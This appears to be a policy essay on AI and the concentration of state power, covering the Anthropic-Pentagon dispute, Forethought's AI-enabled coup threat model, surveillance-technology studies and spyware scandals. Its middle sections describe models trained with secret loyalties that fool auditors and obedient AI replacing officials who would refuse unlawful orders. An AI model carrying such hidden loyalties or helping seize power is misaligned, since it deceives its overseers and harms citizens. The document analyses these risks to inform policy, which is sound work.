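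However, one supplier's refusal is hardly a veto when the government can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. In Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the company's lawyer argues that a government that dislikes the product can choose not to buy it. Lin agreed that the department may choose its suppliers. The courts were deciding whether the department could also shut Anthropic out of other firms' defence work, so a person could believe that elected officials should control the armed forces and still side with the company. Retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

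The appeal to democracy is also weaker when the legislature has not voted on the issue. Congress has never voted to allow mass AI analysis of purchased data about Americans, and Hegseth imposed "any lawful use" by memorandum. Amodei's refusal did not settle the question either, but it forced officials to defend their position in open court, where the public learned more about the terms for military use of AI than any agency had volunteered.

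One company's refusal doesn't prevent the use, because another supplier can step in. If every capable developer refused together, the limit would hold, but the companies would have something much closer to the veto that Hegseth complained of. Company limits are therefore a poor permanent substitute for legislation, even for people who support this company's refusal.

### How long a contractual limit lasts

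Anthropic's two bans held as long as the department accepted them. During that time, the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and did not regard the terms as a security risk. There is no public evidence that the department broke them, though Anthropic could not have known if it had. The dispute began when the department wanted Claude on a new platform and reopened the terms. Because frontier models last only a few months, a supplier should expect such negotiations often.

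Anthropic never gave way on the two bans, but within hours the department had another supplier. The contract restricted only the department's use of Claude. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also went untested, so it is unclear whether a supplier could keep its terms if the government insisted on having the product.

After its refusal, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A smaller firm might not have survived long enough to sue. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive. That is a litigant's description, but other suppliers can read the judgment and estimate what a similar refusal could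 cost them.

Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI argues that companies are in a weak position because each negotiates alone, and that a shared standard would give them more political weight to resist pressure. The OpenAI agreement modestly supports her argument. Barak thinks the publicity around it gave the industry a chance to treat mass surveillance as a risk to track, like cyberattacks and biological weapons. He notes that the department's earlier contract with Anthropic, which contained both bans, had attracted relatively little attention.

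## The argument that exclusive access concentrates power

When laws and contracts put few limits on how a government uses AI, it matters more whether the government also has better AI than everyone else. The argument that exclusive access, the extreme form of unequal access, concentrates power has five premises:

1. Safety rules will keep the strongest models from the public.
2. The state, or people it chooses, will keep access to them.
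3. These models matter for gaining and holding power.
4. The checks on rulers weaken when the people who provide them lack comparable tools, or when AI replaces the people whose cooperation rulers need.
5. Some officeholders would use the advantage.

If all five premises are true, safety rules could help people in office gain and keep power, even if the officials who wrote the rules only wanted to stop criminals. But even if each premise had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33% if they were independent. They probably aren't independent, because a more useful model is also more tempting to misuse, so the chance would be somewhat higher.

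The events of 2026 and the exemptions in AI laws mainly support the first two premises. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for the other three.

### Three risk factors for a coup

The report examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and either can refuse. AI could reduce this dependence in three ways, which the report calls risk factors.

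The first is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce follows the instructions of one leader. Suppose a country under threat buys robots to replace its soldiers. The manufacturer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first, so in some situations they carry out illegal orders. This can happen even if nobody is planning a coup when the army buys the robots. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and it is hard to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law.

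A model has a secret loyalty if it seems to serve the institution using it but actually advances someone else's interests. The authors think the head of an AI company would be best placed to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the company's research and few employees are left to notice.

Exclusive access, in the report's sense, means a few people have much better AI than everyone else for tasks such as political strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. If their rivals had equally good AI, each could keep the others in check.

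Exclusive access worsens the other two risks, obedient military systems and secretly loyal models. A president whose AI adviser is far better than his opponents' could ask it how to win the political argument for putting obedient systems in the army. A company head with the best research models could use them to hide a loyalty in a model that auditors with weaker models couldn't find. A secret loyalty can also create exclusive access, because the model could work better for one person than for everyone else.

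| Risk factor | Needs AI far beyond that of April 2025 | Needs AI deployed in key institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Yes | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusive access | Yes | No |

Forethought's report explicitly assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. It also assumes that developers could run millions of copies, each able to do a month's thinking in a day. If AI also sped up AI research, the leading developer could pull far ahead of its rivals.

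The claims about hacking became much less speculative in 2026, when Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws and the NSA began using it. The claims about AI staffing armies and ministries are still forecasts. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (May 2026) that AI had yet to transform the American executive branch, which adopts software slowly.

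### Who keeps the strongest models

In 2025, Forethought predicted that developers would probably withhold the most powerful hacking abilities for safety reasons, and that heads of state might demand access on national security grounds. Within fourteen months, Anthropic had restricted Mythos and President Trump had signed his order on early government access. These events support the first two premises, but the premises have held only for short periods so far. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reached the public within weeks of the government's intervention, and the size of the state's advantage depends on how quickly others catch up.

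One objection is that even if the first premise is true, the restrictions are justified because wide access would also arm terrorists and criminals. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, also by Hadshar, acknowledges that the risk of catastrophic misuse of biological weapons would be much lower if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. She thinks there are other ways to manage that risk, such as regulation and international coordination.

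Davidson gives a different answer in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Very few people want to kill everyone, but many want more power, and some of them already run governments and AI companies. He therefore considers AI-enabled coups a more important risk than AI-enabled biological terrorism, though he admits he hasn't compared them in depth. His point about motives is sound, but the comparison also depends on what each act requires. One person could start an epidemic, whereas a president who wants to become a dictator has to overcome courts, voters and rivals.

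The objection is also weaker than it looks, because Forethought proposes sharing dangerous capabilities only among several institutions that can watch one another. The risk of terrorism is a good reason to withhold a model that can design weapons from the public, but it doesn't justify giving a president one that the legislature's experts can't examine.

The second premise concerns the state, but company leaders may be the greater danger. A company has exclusive access to its new model by default, whereas a president has to ask for it or order it. A company also trains the model, so it can more easily give it a hidden loyalty. Davidson accepts that a company can get exclusive access more easily, but he thinks it would find it harder to use that access to take over a country. A company has no authority over soldiers, so it would have to conceal its control of the systems it sold to the army,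 perhaps for years, while researchers invented better tests for hidden loyalties. A president could ask for obedient systems openly and justify the request by the chain of command. Armed forces also use many different systems, and Davidson doubts that one company could be sure of controlling enough of them.

Hadshar warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, suggested that leaders who fear a coup might install their own allies to supervise the AI companies. The danger from companies is a good reason to supervise them, but the choice of supervisors also matters.

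### Whether a better model brings more power

Having a model isn't enough to change anything, just as a president with a brilliant adviser still needs legal authority, money and people willing to act on the advice. Hadshar accepts that very good AI "doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions" and expects today's powerful people to fight hard to keep their positions.

Davidson is also cautious about this step. When AXRP host Daniel Filan asked him whether a president could stage a coup with exclusive access alone, he replied that this was "a lot less clear" than the case of a president with obedient military systems. He said the most obvious use of a superior adviser would be to work out how to get such systems deployed, and that without them the coup would depend on "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligent AI. A president with an obedient robot army wouldn't need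 a superior adviser, because the strategy would be obvious.

It is also uncertain how good AI will be at politics. Davidson recalled a study in which AI comments on a Reddit forum were more persuasive than almost all human ones. He expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding, because a computer can check quickly whether a program works, while a political plan may take years to succeed or fail. Hadshar allows that AI's persuasiveness may have a low ceiling.

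Even a very persuasive model gives its owner little advantage if the other side has one that is nearly as good. Once a model goes on general sale, the president's opponents can buy much the same advice. This is very different from the report's scenario, in which a few people have a vast AI workforce and everybody else has much weaker tools.

The best reply is that an advantage doesn't have to be overwhelming to matter. Elections and court cases are sometimes close, and a government can combine a small lead in AI with powers its opponents lack. This reply supports the claim that power could concentrate more slowly and less dramatically than in a coup.

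### The people whose cooperation rulers need

Under the fourth premise, checks can weaken in two ways. The first is that the people who check the government have worse tools than it does. A judge may have to rule on a surveillance programme that neither she nor her clerks can examine properly. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI could also let agencies act before a court has time to stop them, leaving the victims to seek compensation afterwards. They also think Congress will find it harder than the president to exploit AI, because its members rarely act together.

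The second way is for AI to replace the people who might refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. American officials have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and they may fear prosecution under the next president if they comply. Some also leak information. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, which insiders exposed. An AI system has no career or conscience to protect unless its developers train it to behave as if it did, and a government would normally want it to keep secrets.

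This second effect doesn't require AI to replace everyone. Suppose an unlawful order needs the help of 50 officials, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If AI does the work of 40 of them and never refuses or leaks, the chance falls to about 18%.

One objection to this premise is that a modern state is made up of agencies that compete with one another and often disobey central leadership. The NSA, for example, was working with Anthropic on Mythos soon after its parent department labelled the company a supply chain risk.

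Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, replies that AI could end this disorder. He recalls from his time as a lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division that civil servants had enormous autonomy because no president could supervise millions of employees. He argues that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026). An AI system that reviewed routine decisions throughout the government could apply the president's preferences to all of them.

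Rozenshtein is probably right that such a system would make agencies easier to control. But it would need instructions from one office, access to every agency's records and the authority to override local managers. Agencies that bought different models and wrote their own rules for them could quarrel as much as before. The objection therefore has some force today, but will weaken if the White House takes over how agencies configure their AI.

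AI models might also refuse to help overthrow a constitution, because of the same training that makes them refuse to help build a bomb. Another LessWrong commenter asked why developers train "helpful-only" models, which comply with almost any request, instead of never making them. A reply on behalf of the report called this suggestion plausible and added that developers could make such models only for particular tests and then delete them.

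The model's refusal would be a safeguard against a blatant request, but it has limits. Forethought notes that much of the work of gaining power looks like ordinary politics, such as lobbying, and that a harmful pattern might appear only over many sessions. Government contracts often forbid the developer from keeping any data, so the developer may not be able to look for the pattern. The customer may also object to the refusals, as the Defense Department did with Claude.

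Refusals by a model are also less independent than refusals by people. If 40 officials receive an unlawful order, one may refuse on grounds of conscience even if the others comply, but 40 copies of the same model will probably all refuse or all comply. A government that found wording the model accepted could use it every time.

### Officeholders who would use the advantage

The fifth premise is modest, because it requires only that some officeholders would use the advantage. According to Forethought, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, although even attempted coups are rare in mature democracies. Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power are a bigger concern there. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but, even without advanced AI, was widely considered authoritarian by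 2020.

Fear of the AI itself might deter some people. A model that can deceive everyone else for its owner might also be deceiving its owner. Filan suggested that even a 1-in-20 chance of this should worry a company head who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company willing to sell the model would already have judged it safe enough, and might not think a hidden loyalty made it much more dangerous. But he accepted that someone planning a coup would want to spread the model quickly, which a cautious company might hesitate to do.

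Many people who would never plan a coup might still take an easy opportunity to seize power. This is why Forethought's researchers think safeguards could help even though a determined leader might remove them. Unequal access matters for this premise for the same reason. An official who receives a capability for a good purpose, such as protecting power stations, may later find it useful against a rival.

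Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would build superintelligent AI with few effective checks on their leaders. He was less sure that anyone would take a flagrantly illegal step, or that the plan would work. A 40% chance for each of these two steps gives 16%, and he added that the figure might need to be higher because a coup could come from either a company or a president. The number is too rough to guide policy, but his reasoning shows that he expects much of the protection against a coup to come from people's reluctance to attempt one and from technical difficulty.

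### The gradual route

A government can also gain power lawfully and slowly, using AI that already exists. Rozenshtein says that none of the mechanisms he describes requires superintelligence. They mostly extend powers that presidents already have.

Surveillance is the simplest example. The cost of labour used to limit it, but Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video, can do work that once took 2,000.

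Easier detection of offences also changes law enforcement. Legislators write strict laws assuming that officials will have time to pursue only the serious cases. Rozenshtein worries about a government that uses AI to punish every offence. A government that detects every offence and then chooses whom to punish poses a greater risk of concentrating power.

Suppose a country has 100,000 small businesses, of which 30,000 break some minor rule each year, and inspectors can visit only 1,000. A minister who wanted to hurt 500 owners who fund the opposition would have to use half of the visits on them, which someone would notice, and he would catch about 150 offenders. If an AI system found all 30,000 offences in tax and licensing records, he could prosecute the same 150 without any visits. The charges would all be true, but to prove bias, the owners would need to know about the other 29,850 offenders,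 and only the government would have that list. American courts require the defendant to show that the government spared similar offenders.

Emergencies and secrecy can extend these powers. The United States had more than 40 continuing national emergencies when Rozenshtein gave his lecture in October 2025, and courts usually defer to presidents on such matters. He also borrows the law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" to describe classified AI programmes. Outsiders can't see inside them, and even the officials running them may be unable to explain why the AI reached a decision.

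Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes how the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner, giving it the latest models before an election, and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Conner works for a think tank close to the Democratic Party, but the example would work equally well with the parties reversed. He also imagines a president who blocks one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested.

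Conner presents both cases as hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that either party's committee has received such access. The advantage might also be small, since a campaign with a model one month newer would still need a candidate people liked, and its rival could use last month's model. But the example is worrying even if the model isn't a superhuman strategist, because one party could secure its email before the other. The excluded party couldn't complain in time because the list of partners is secret.

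Gradual concentration of power is more likely than a coup because each step can be legal and officials can defend each one separately. The slower pace also gives courts and voters more chances to reverse it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* treats a coup as the extreme case and the erosion of checks on power as the short-term problem.

### The weakest premise

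The third premise is the weakest, at least as a claim about exclusive access. A better model doesn't by itself give anyone control of a court, an army or a tax office. Davidson's account of a coup by exclusive access alone depends either on AI far more capable than anything available or on a second step, the deployment of obedient systems. The fourth premise has better support, because officials and soldiers have often refused or exposed unlawful orders. But half of it has little to do with exclusive access, since a president could replace reluctant officials with AI even if every citizen could use the same system.

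If the public received the government's best model tomorrow, the governing party would lose most of its advantage in Conner's example, because its rival could use the same tool to secure its own email. Journalists and defence lawyers could better check what the government's systems had done, if they could get the records. But the minister in the small-business example would lose almost nothing, because the public still could not see the tax files or prosecute anyone. Wider access would therefore help most against campaign advantages, while preventing surveillance, selective enforcement and the replacement of officials would require limits on the government's own conduct.

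## What states have done with advanced surveillance tools

Nobody has measured what a government gains from a frontier model that its opponents lack. The nearest evidence comes from older technologies that governments have used on their own citizens, such as facial recognition, internet censorship and phone spyware. Spyware is the closest parallel to a restricted AI model, because the best-known spyware maker said it sold only to governments.

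### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2023) tests whether facial recognition helps Chinese officials prevent unrest. It matches 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with local security agencies' purchases from facial-recognition firms, identified in a database of nearly 3 million government contracts.

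When unrest was higher in one quarter, local police in China bought more facial recognition software in the next. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) was associated with an increase in purchases of 0.2 standard deviations. To test whether unrest caused the purchases, the economists used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a local crowd gathers, but it gives the police no obvious reason of its own to buy software. The estimate based on weather was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

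It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists compared how much unrest rose in different places when the weather favored it. An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the increase by a quarter, so weather that would normally bring 100 extra incidents brought about 75. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the increase was cut by about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

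The estimated reduction of a quarter is rough, and its standard error means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to a half. The causal claim is also weaker here than for the purchases, because the weather is random but the stock of police AI isn't. A city that bought a lot of AI may also have recruited more informants. The economists checked several rival explanations, including police hiring, past unrest and the career ambitions of local leaders, and none accounted for the result. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests the result doesn't simply reflect well-run or modern local governments.

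The contracts also helped the industry. Firms that won their first security contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and roughly half of the additional products were for commercial customers. These firms were also more likely to start exporting. Government spending on repression therefore paid for better technology, including some that could be used for further repression.

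This is good evidence that a surveillance tool can weaken a check on the state, since protest is one of the few checks Chinese citizens have left. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of exclusive access. The same industry sold visual recognition to shops, but a shopkeeper couldn't match customers against a police database or arrest them. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. The police's advantage came largely from their records and legal powers, which they would have kept even if everyone had owned the same software. Beraja and his colleagues also don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

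### Buying surveillance AI abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries sold surveillance AI to 136. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of unrest. The paper found no such pattern in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

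Election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The economists who found this correlation warn that the imports did not necessarily cause the decline, since a ruler who is tightening control might buy cameras and harass the opposition as part of the same plan. Arms imports from China followed a similar pattern, which fits that explanation.

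They also found that only 1 of the 21 heavier importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter importers. This is consistent with entrenchment, but the numbers are very small. If the six democratisations had fallen at random among the 44 countries, the heavier importers would have had one or none about 11% of the time.

Mature democracies averaged 18 deals each for this technology, against 8.5 for the other countries, and the study found no decline in the quality of their elections from importing China's version. This counts against the idea that the tools themselves undo democracy. But the study's measure covers conditions such as whether the opposition can run and whether monitors attend, so it could miss covert police surveillance of reporters. The data also end in 2021, before governments could use the current generation of general-purpose models.

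### Do digital tools keep dictators in power?

In 2020 the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright argued in Foreign Affairs that digital tools were making dictatorships last longer. Democracy Digest quotes their finding that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has ruled for nearly 25 since. This comparison alone doesn't establish that technology was responsible. Coups brought down about a third of the dictatorships that fell before 2001 but only 9% of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, and a decline in coups would lengthen the average reign even without digital tools.

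*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) scored dictatorships on six expert ratings, including internet shutdowns, social media monitoring and censorship. When a regime's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of any protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58%. Torture and political killings increased, probably because surveillance helps police identify whom to arrest. In Egypt, for example, officials hacked dissidents' phones and used what they found to choose targets, and at least 33 opposition figures were arrested.

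The evidence on survival is mixed. Dictatorships that scored one unit higher on digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, against an average risk of 3.7%. If the tools caused that whole difference, the chance of collapse within ten years would fall from about 31% to 22%. But the result wasn't statistically significant under other standard methods, and when individual regimes were followed over time, increasing digital repression had almost no effect on their survival. This second test is better evidence because it compares each regime with itself, not with countries as different as North Korea and Mozambique. However, with only 41 collapses, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

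Most dictators don't seem to be held back by a lack of technical skill. Eritrea and Tajikistan repress more than their digital capacity would suggest, since a government that controls the network can switch it off. Daminov (2024), in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?*, compared 83 non-democratic regimes and found that some technologically advanced ones rarely used covert digital repression, while some less advanced ones used it often. A ban on selling advanced tools to dictators would do little to prevent cruder methods such as network shutdowns.

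Protest is only one of the threats rulers face. *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) points out that insiders remove most authoritarian leaders, often by coup. A coup can replace the leader and leave the regime intact, so a tool that protects a ruling party from crowds may not protect its leader. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, suggests that tools of control may also create the discontent they are meant to suppress.

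### Pegasus, sold only to governments

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone, reads its encrypted messages and can turn on its microphone. Some versions need no action from the phone's owner. NSO said it sold Pegasus only to vetted government agencies for use against terrorism and serious crime, and Israel's defence ministry had to license its exports. These restrictions resembled those that now govern the most dangerous AI models, in that they kept journalists and opposition parties, as well as criminals, from buying the tool.

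European Parliament investigators found that NSO, the maker of Pegasus spyware, had sold to 22 users in at least 14 EU countries. Poland bought Pegasus in 2017. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PEGA committee draft report reveals rampant spyware abuse in Europe*, the government at first denied the purchase, but the governing party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, confirmed it in January 2022. By then Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found that someone hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, while he was running the main opposition party's election campaign. State television had broadcast altered versions of his messages.

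The Polish case comes closest to what critics of trusted-partner lists fear, because a governing party had a tool during an election that its rival lacked. Kaczyński's party won 44% of the vote in 2019, against 27% for Brejza's alliance. The hacking probably didn't decide the result, given that lead, though the party lost its majority in the Senate, where several races were close. In 2024 Poland's new prosecutor general said that the authorities had used Pegasus on 578 people over six years. Some of them may have been genuine suspects.

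In Hungary, forensic tests found traces of Pegasus on the phone of the investigative reporter Szabolcs Panyi. In December 2026 the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, made much wider accusations against his predecessor, Viktor Orbán. Teraz.sk's *Magyar* (2026) reports that, according to Magyar, an internal investigation involving the Constitution Protection Office, a domestic intelligence agency, uncovered systematic abuse of power. The alleged targets included opponents, critics, businesspeople and Magyar's own family, and he has asked parliament to declassify the report (ENIKOS's *Ουγγαρία* (2026)). He also accused Orbán's government of using the intelligence services to watch Tisza, the party that later defeated it (Коммерсантъ's *Мадьяр обвинил Орбана в использовании спецслужб для слежки за «Тисой»* (2026)). Publishing the report is important because Magyar is both the accuser and an alleged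 victim.

In Spain, judges are known to have approved only some of the reported surveillance of the Catalan independence movement. In 2022 Citizen Lab reported that at least 65 people linked to the movement had been targeted with spyware. The head of Spain's intelligence agency told a parliamentary committee that judges had authorised surveillance of 18 people, and the government dismissed her soon afterwards. The government never fully explained who had targeted the others.

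In Mexico, researchers found in 2017 that the targets of Pegasus spyware included journalists, lawyers for the families of 43 missing students, and campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. The next year, Andrés Manuel López Obrador won the presidency from the party that had bought the spyware and promised that the spying would stop. Investigators later found that Pegasus had infected the phones of two journalists and a human rights defender between 2019 and 2021, while he was in office.

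### What voters, parliaments and courts did

The record does not clearly show that voters punish governments caught with spyware, even with Greece included. Someone there tried to infect the phone of the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis with a rival product called Predator. The Greek government admitted tapping his calls but denied using Predator.

| Country | When the scandal broke | Next national election | Did the governing party keep power? |
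|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 2017 | 2018 | No |
| Hungary | 2021 | 2022 | Yes, until 2026 |
| Poland | 2021 | 2023 | No |
| Spain | 2022 | 2023 | Yes, with the votes of Catalan parties |
| Greece | 2022 | 2023 | Yes |

Two of the five governments lost the next election, but voters in both countries had many other reasons to want a change. The table also includes only cases that came to light, usually because a victim had a phone tested, so it leaves out any government whose spyware worked and stayed secret. Polish voters didn't know about the hacking when they voted in 2019, so they couldn't take it into account.

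The European Parliament spent a year on its spyware inquiry and adopted its committee's findings in 2023. In *Spyware*, its members condemned the use of spyware to intimidate opponents, silence critical media and manipulate elections, and found major violations of EU law in Poland and Hungary. But Insurance Journal (2023) reports that they admitted having no conclusive proof, because national authorities hadn't cooperated. Party loyalty was also a problem. Before the votes, Agence Europe reported that the centre-right group was expected to abstain on Greece and the centre-left group on Spain, where their respective allies governed. The Parliament could only make recommendations, and national governments could answer many of its questions by citing national security.

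Courts did more against the spyware supplier NSO than against the governments that used its tools. WhatsApp sued NSO in the United States over attacks on about 1,400 users. NSO claimed immunity because it worked for foreign governments, but the courts rejected this. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. The judge cut this to about $4 million in October but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. The governments that chose the targets were not defendants.

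In 2024, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges the previous governing party had appointed, ruled that parliament's Pegasus inquiry was unconstitutional. The inquiry continued anyway, and in November 2025 parliament lifted the immunity of Zbigniew Ziobro, the former justice minister. Prosecutors accuse him of crimes including the misuse of a fund for crime victims, part of which paid for Pegasus. Losing an election exposed his party to investigation, but its appointees could still obstruct the investigation.

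Paragon, an Israeli firm that presented itself as an ethical alternative selling only to democracies, has run into similar trouble. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that someone had used Paragon's spyware against about 90 people, including journalists and activists. Italy's government acknowledged being a customer, and Paragon ended its contracts with Italy. Vetting customers can keep a tool from criminals and dictatorships, but it does not reliably predict whom an approved customer will target.

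### AI surveillance since 2025

In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool looked for posts about protests in Western countries and sent reports to Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run on a version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta.

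The next month Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. Foreign students can't vote, and although such a review may well discourage them from speaking, neither report measured this effect. There is no sign that either project needed a model that was unavailable to the public, and in the American case the government's advantage was its power to cancel visas.

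## Whether a state's advantage would last

A better model gives a government an advantage only until others have one as good. Entrenchment requires the advantage to survive elections, court cases and many generations of models, so showing that a government has an advantage doesn't show that it will become entrenched. For example, a government could see every new model early for years and still lose the next election.

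### How much a lead is worth

If the best models double in capability every *d* months and officials are *L* months ahead of the public, the officials' model is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the public's.

| Officials' lead | Ratio if capability doubles every 3 months | Ratio if it doubles every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6.5 months | 4.5 | 2.3 |
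| 12 months | 16 | 4.5 |

The three-month doubling time is an assumption, and it may overstate the leader's advantage. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Firefox maker Mozilla, gives a slower rate, based on a trend fitted to data from the evaluation group METR. The length of task that closed models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured in human working time, doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, if officials had a model that could complete 12-hour tasks, the public's model could complete tasks of about 10.6 hours if it were a month behind and 2.6 hours if it were a year behind.

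Power doesn't grow in proportion to a model's capability. A party whose model handles tasks 16 times as long won't win 16 times as many votes. If both sides' models can find every flaw in a mail server, the better model gives its owner no advantage there. But if the weaker model misses a single flaw, the other side may get into the whole mailbox, and a model that handles tasks only 1.26 times as long could be enough for that.

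The formula also shows that a steady lead doesn't compound. An agency that gets every model a month early stays a month ahead. The ratio grows only if the lead gets longer or the leader's progress speeds up while everyone else's doesn't. If all developers worked three times as fast, the followers would catch up in a third of the time, and the ratio would stay the same. A lasting advantage therefore depends on holding others back.

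### How quickly others catch up

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the leading open-weight models lagged by finding when a publicly sold closed model first matched their scores on a broad index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier, and the gap widens every day until the next release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

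The gap between open-weight and closed models is longer for hacking. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older open-weight models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

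The general gap between open and closed models has not been closing so clearly. The research group behind Barry's figure put it at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mozilla's trend lines suggest that open models are improving faster and would catch up in about 11 months, but so far the gap seems to be holding roughly steady.

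These figures probably understate a government's lead, because they count from the date a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Forethought points out in its report on AI-enabled coups that developers use their models internally for months before releasing them. If officials could use a hacking model three months before its release, a lead of 6.5 months would become 9.5 and the ratio would rise from 4.5 to 9. Some benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on.

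The government's lead also depends on whom it is competing with. An opposition party that pays for a closed model is behind by the length of the preview, plus any time the model then spends with trusted partners. A newspaper that has lost its account, or that won't send a source's files to an outside company, has to use a model it can download. With a one-month preview, the newspaper would be about four months behind in general ability and seven or eight months behind in hacking.

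### How a lead could become permanent

Leicht claims that if AI becomes truly powerful, a government could restrict access to it and maintain those restrictions. Earlier technologies spread because owning the best version didn't help a ruler stop other people from having their own. A ruler couldn't use a big printing press to find and disable small ones. But a government with the best AI could use it to detect developers who were catching up, track advanced chips, and speed up its own research. The first two uses would lengthen everyone else's delay, and the third would shorten the doubling time for the leader alone.

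Chips are the most obvious means of keeping an advantage. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Leicht expects Washington to require hosting companies to ask permission before running a model, and multinationals before sending weights abroad. But China's small share hasn't given American companies a long lead, since Moonshot is only about three months behind with a fraction of the hardware available in China. Chinese developers may be renting chips elsewhere or distilling American models, in which case tighter controls on both could slow them down.

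Leicht contrasts AI with encryption, which the US government failed to contain in the 1990s because it was too easy to copy. But a finished AI model is also easy to copy, because it is a file. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards caught up with the performance of frontier models within a year. Controlling chips would therefore do more to stop new models being trained than to stop people using the ones they already have.

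A government could also restrict open-weight models directly. Leicht expects such restrictions to begin with tighter purchasing rules and quiet pressure on hosting companies. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so officials can call them dangerous, bad for American business and the product of theft. Copies that people had already downloaded would still work, but they would fall further behind every month. With a three-month doubling time, a group stuck with a year-old model would be four doublings behind, a ratio of 16.

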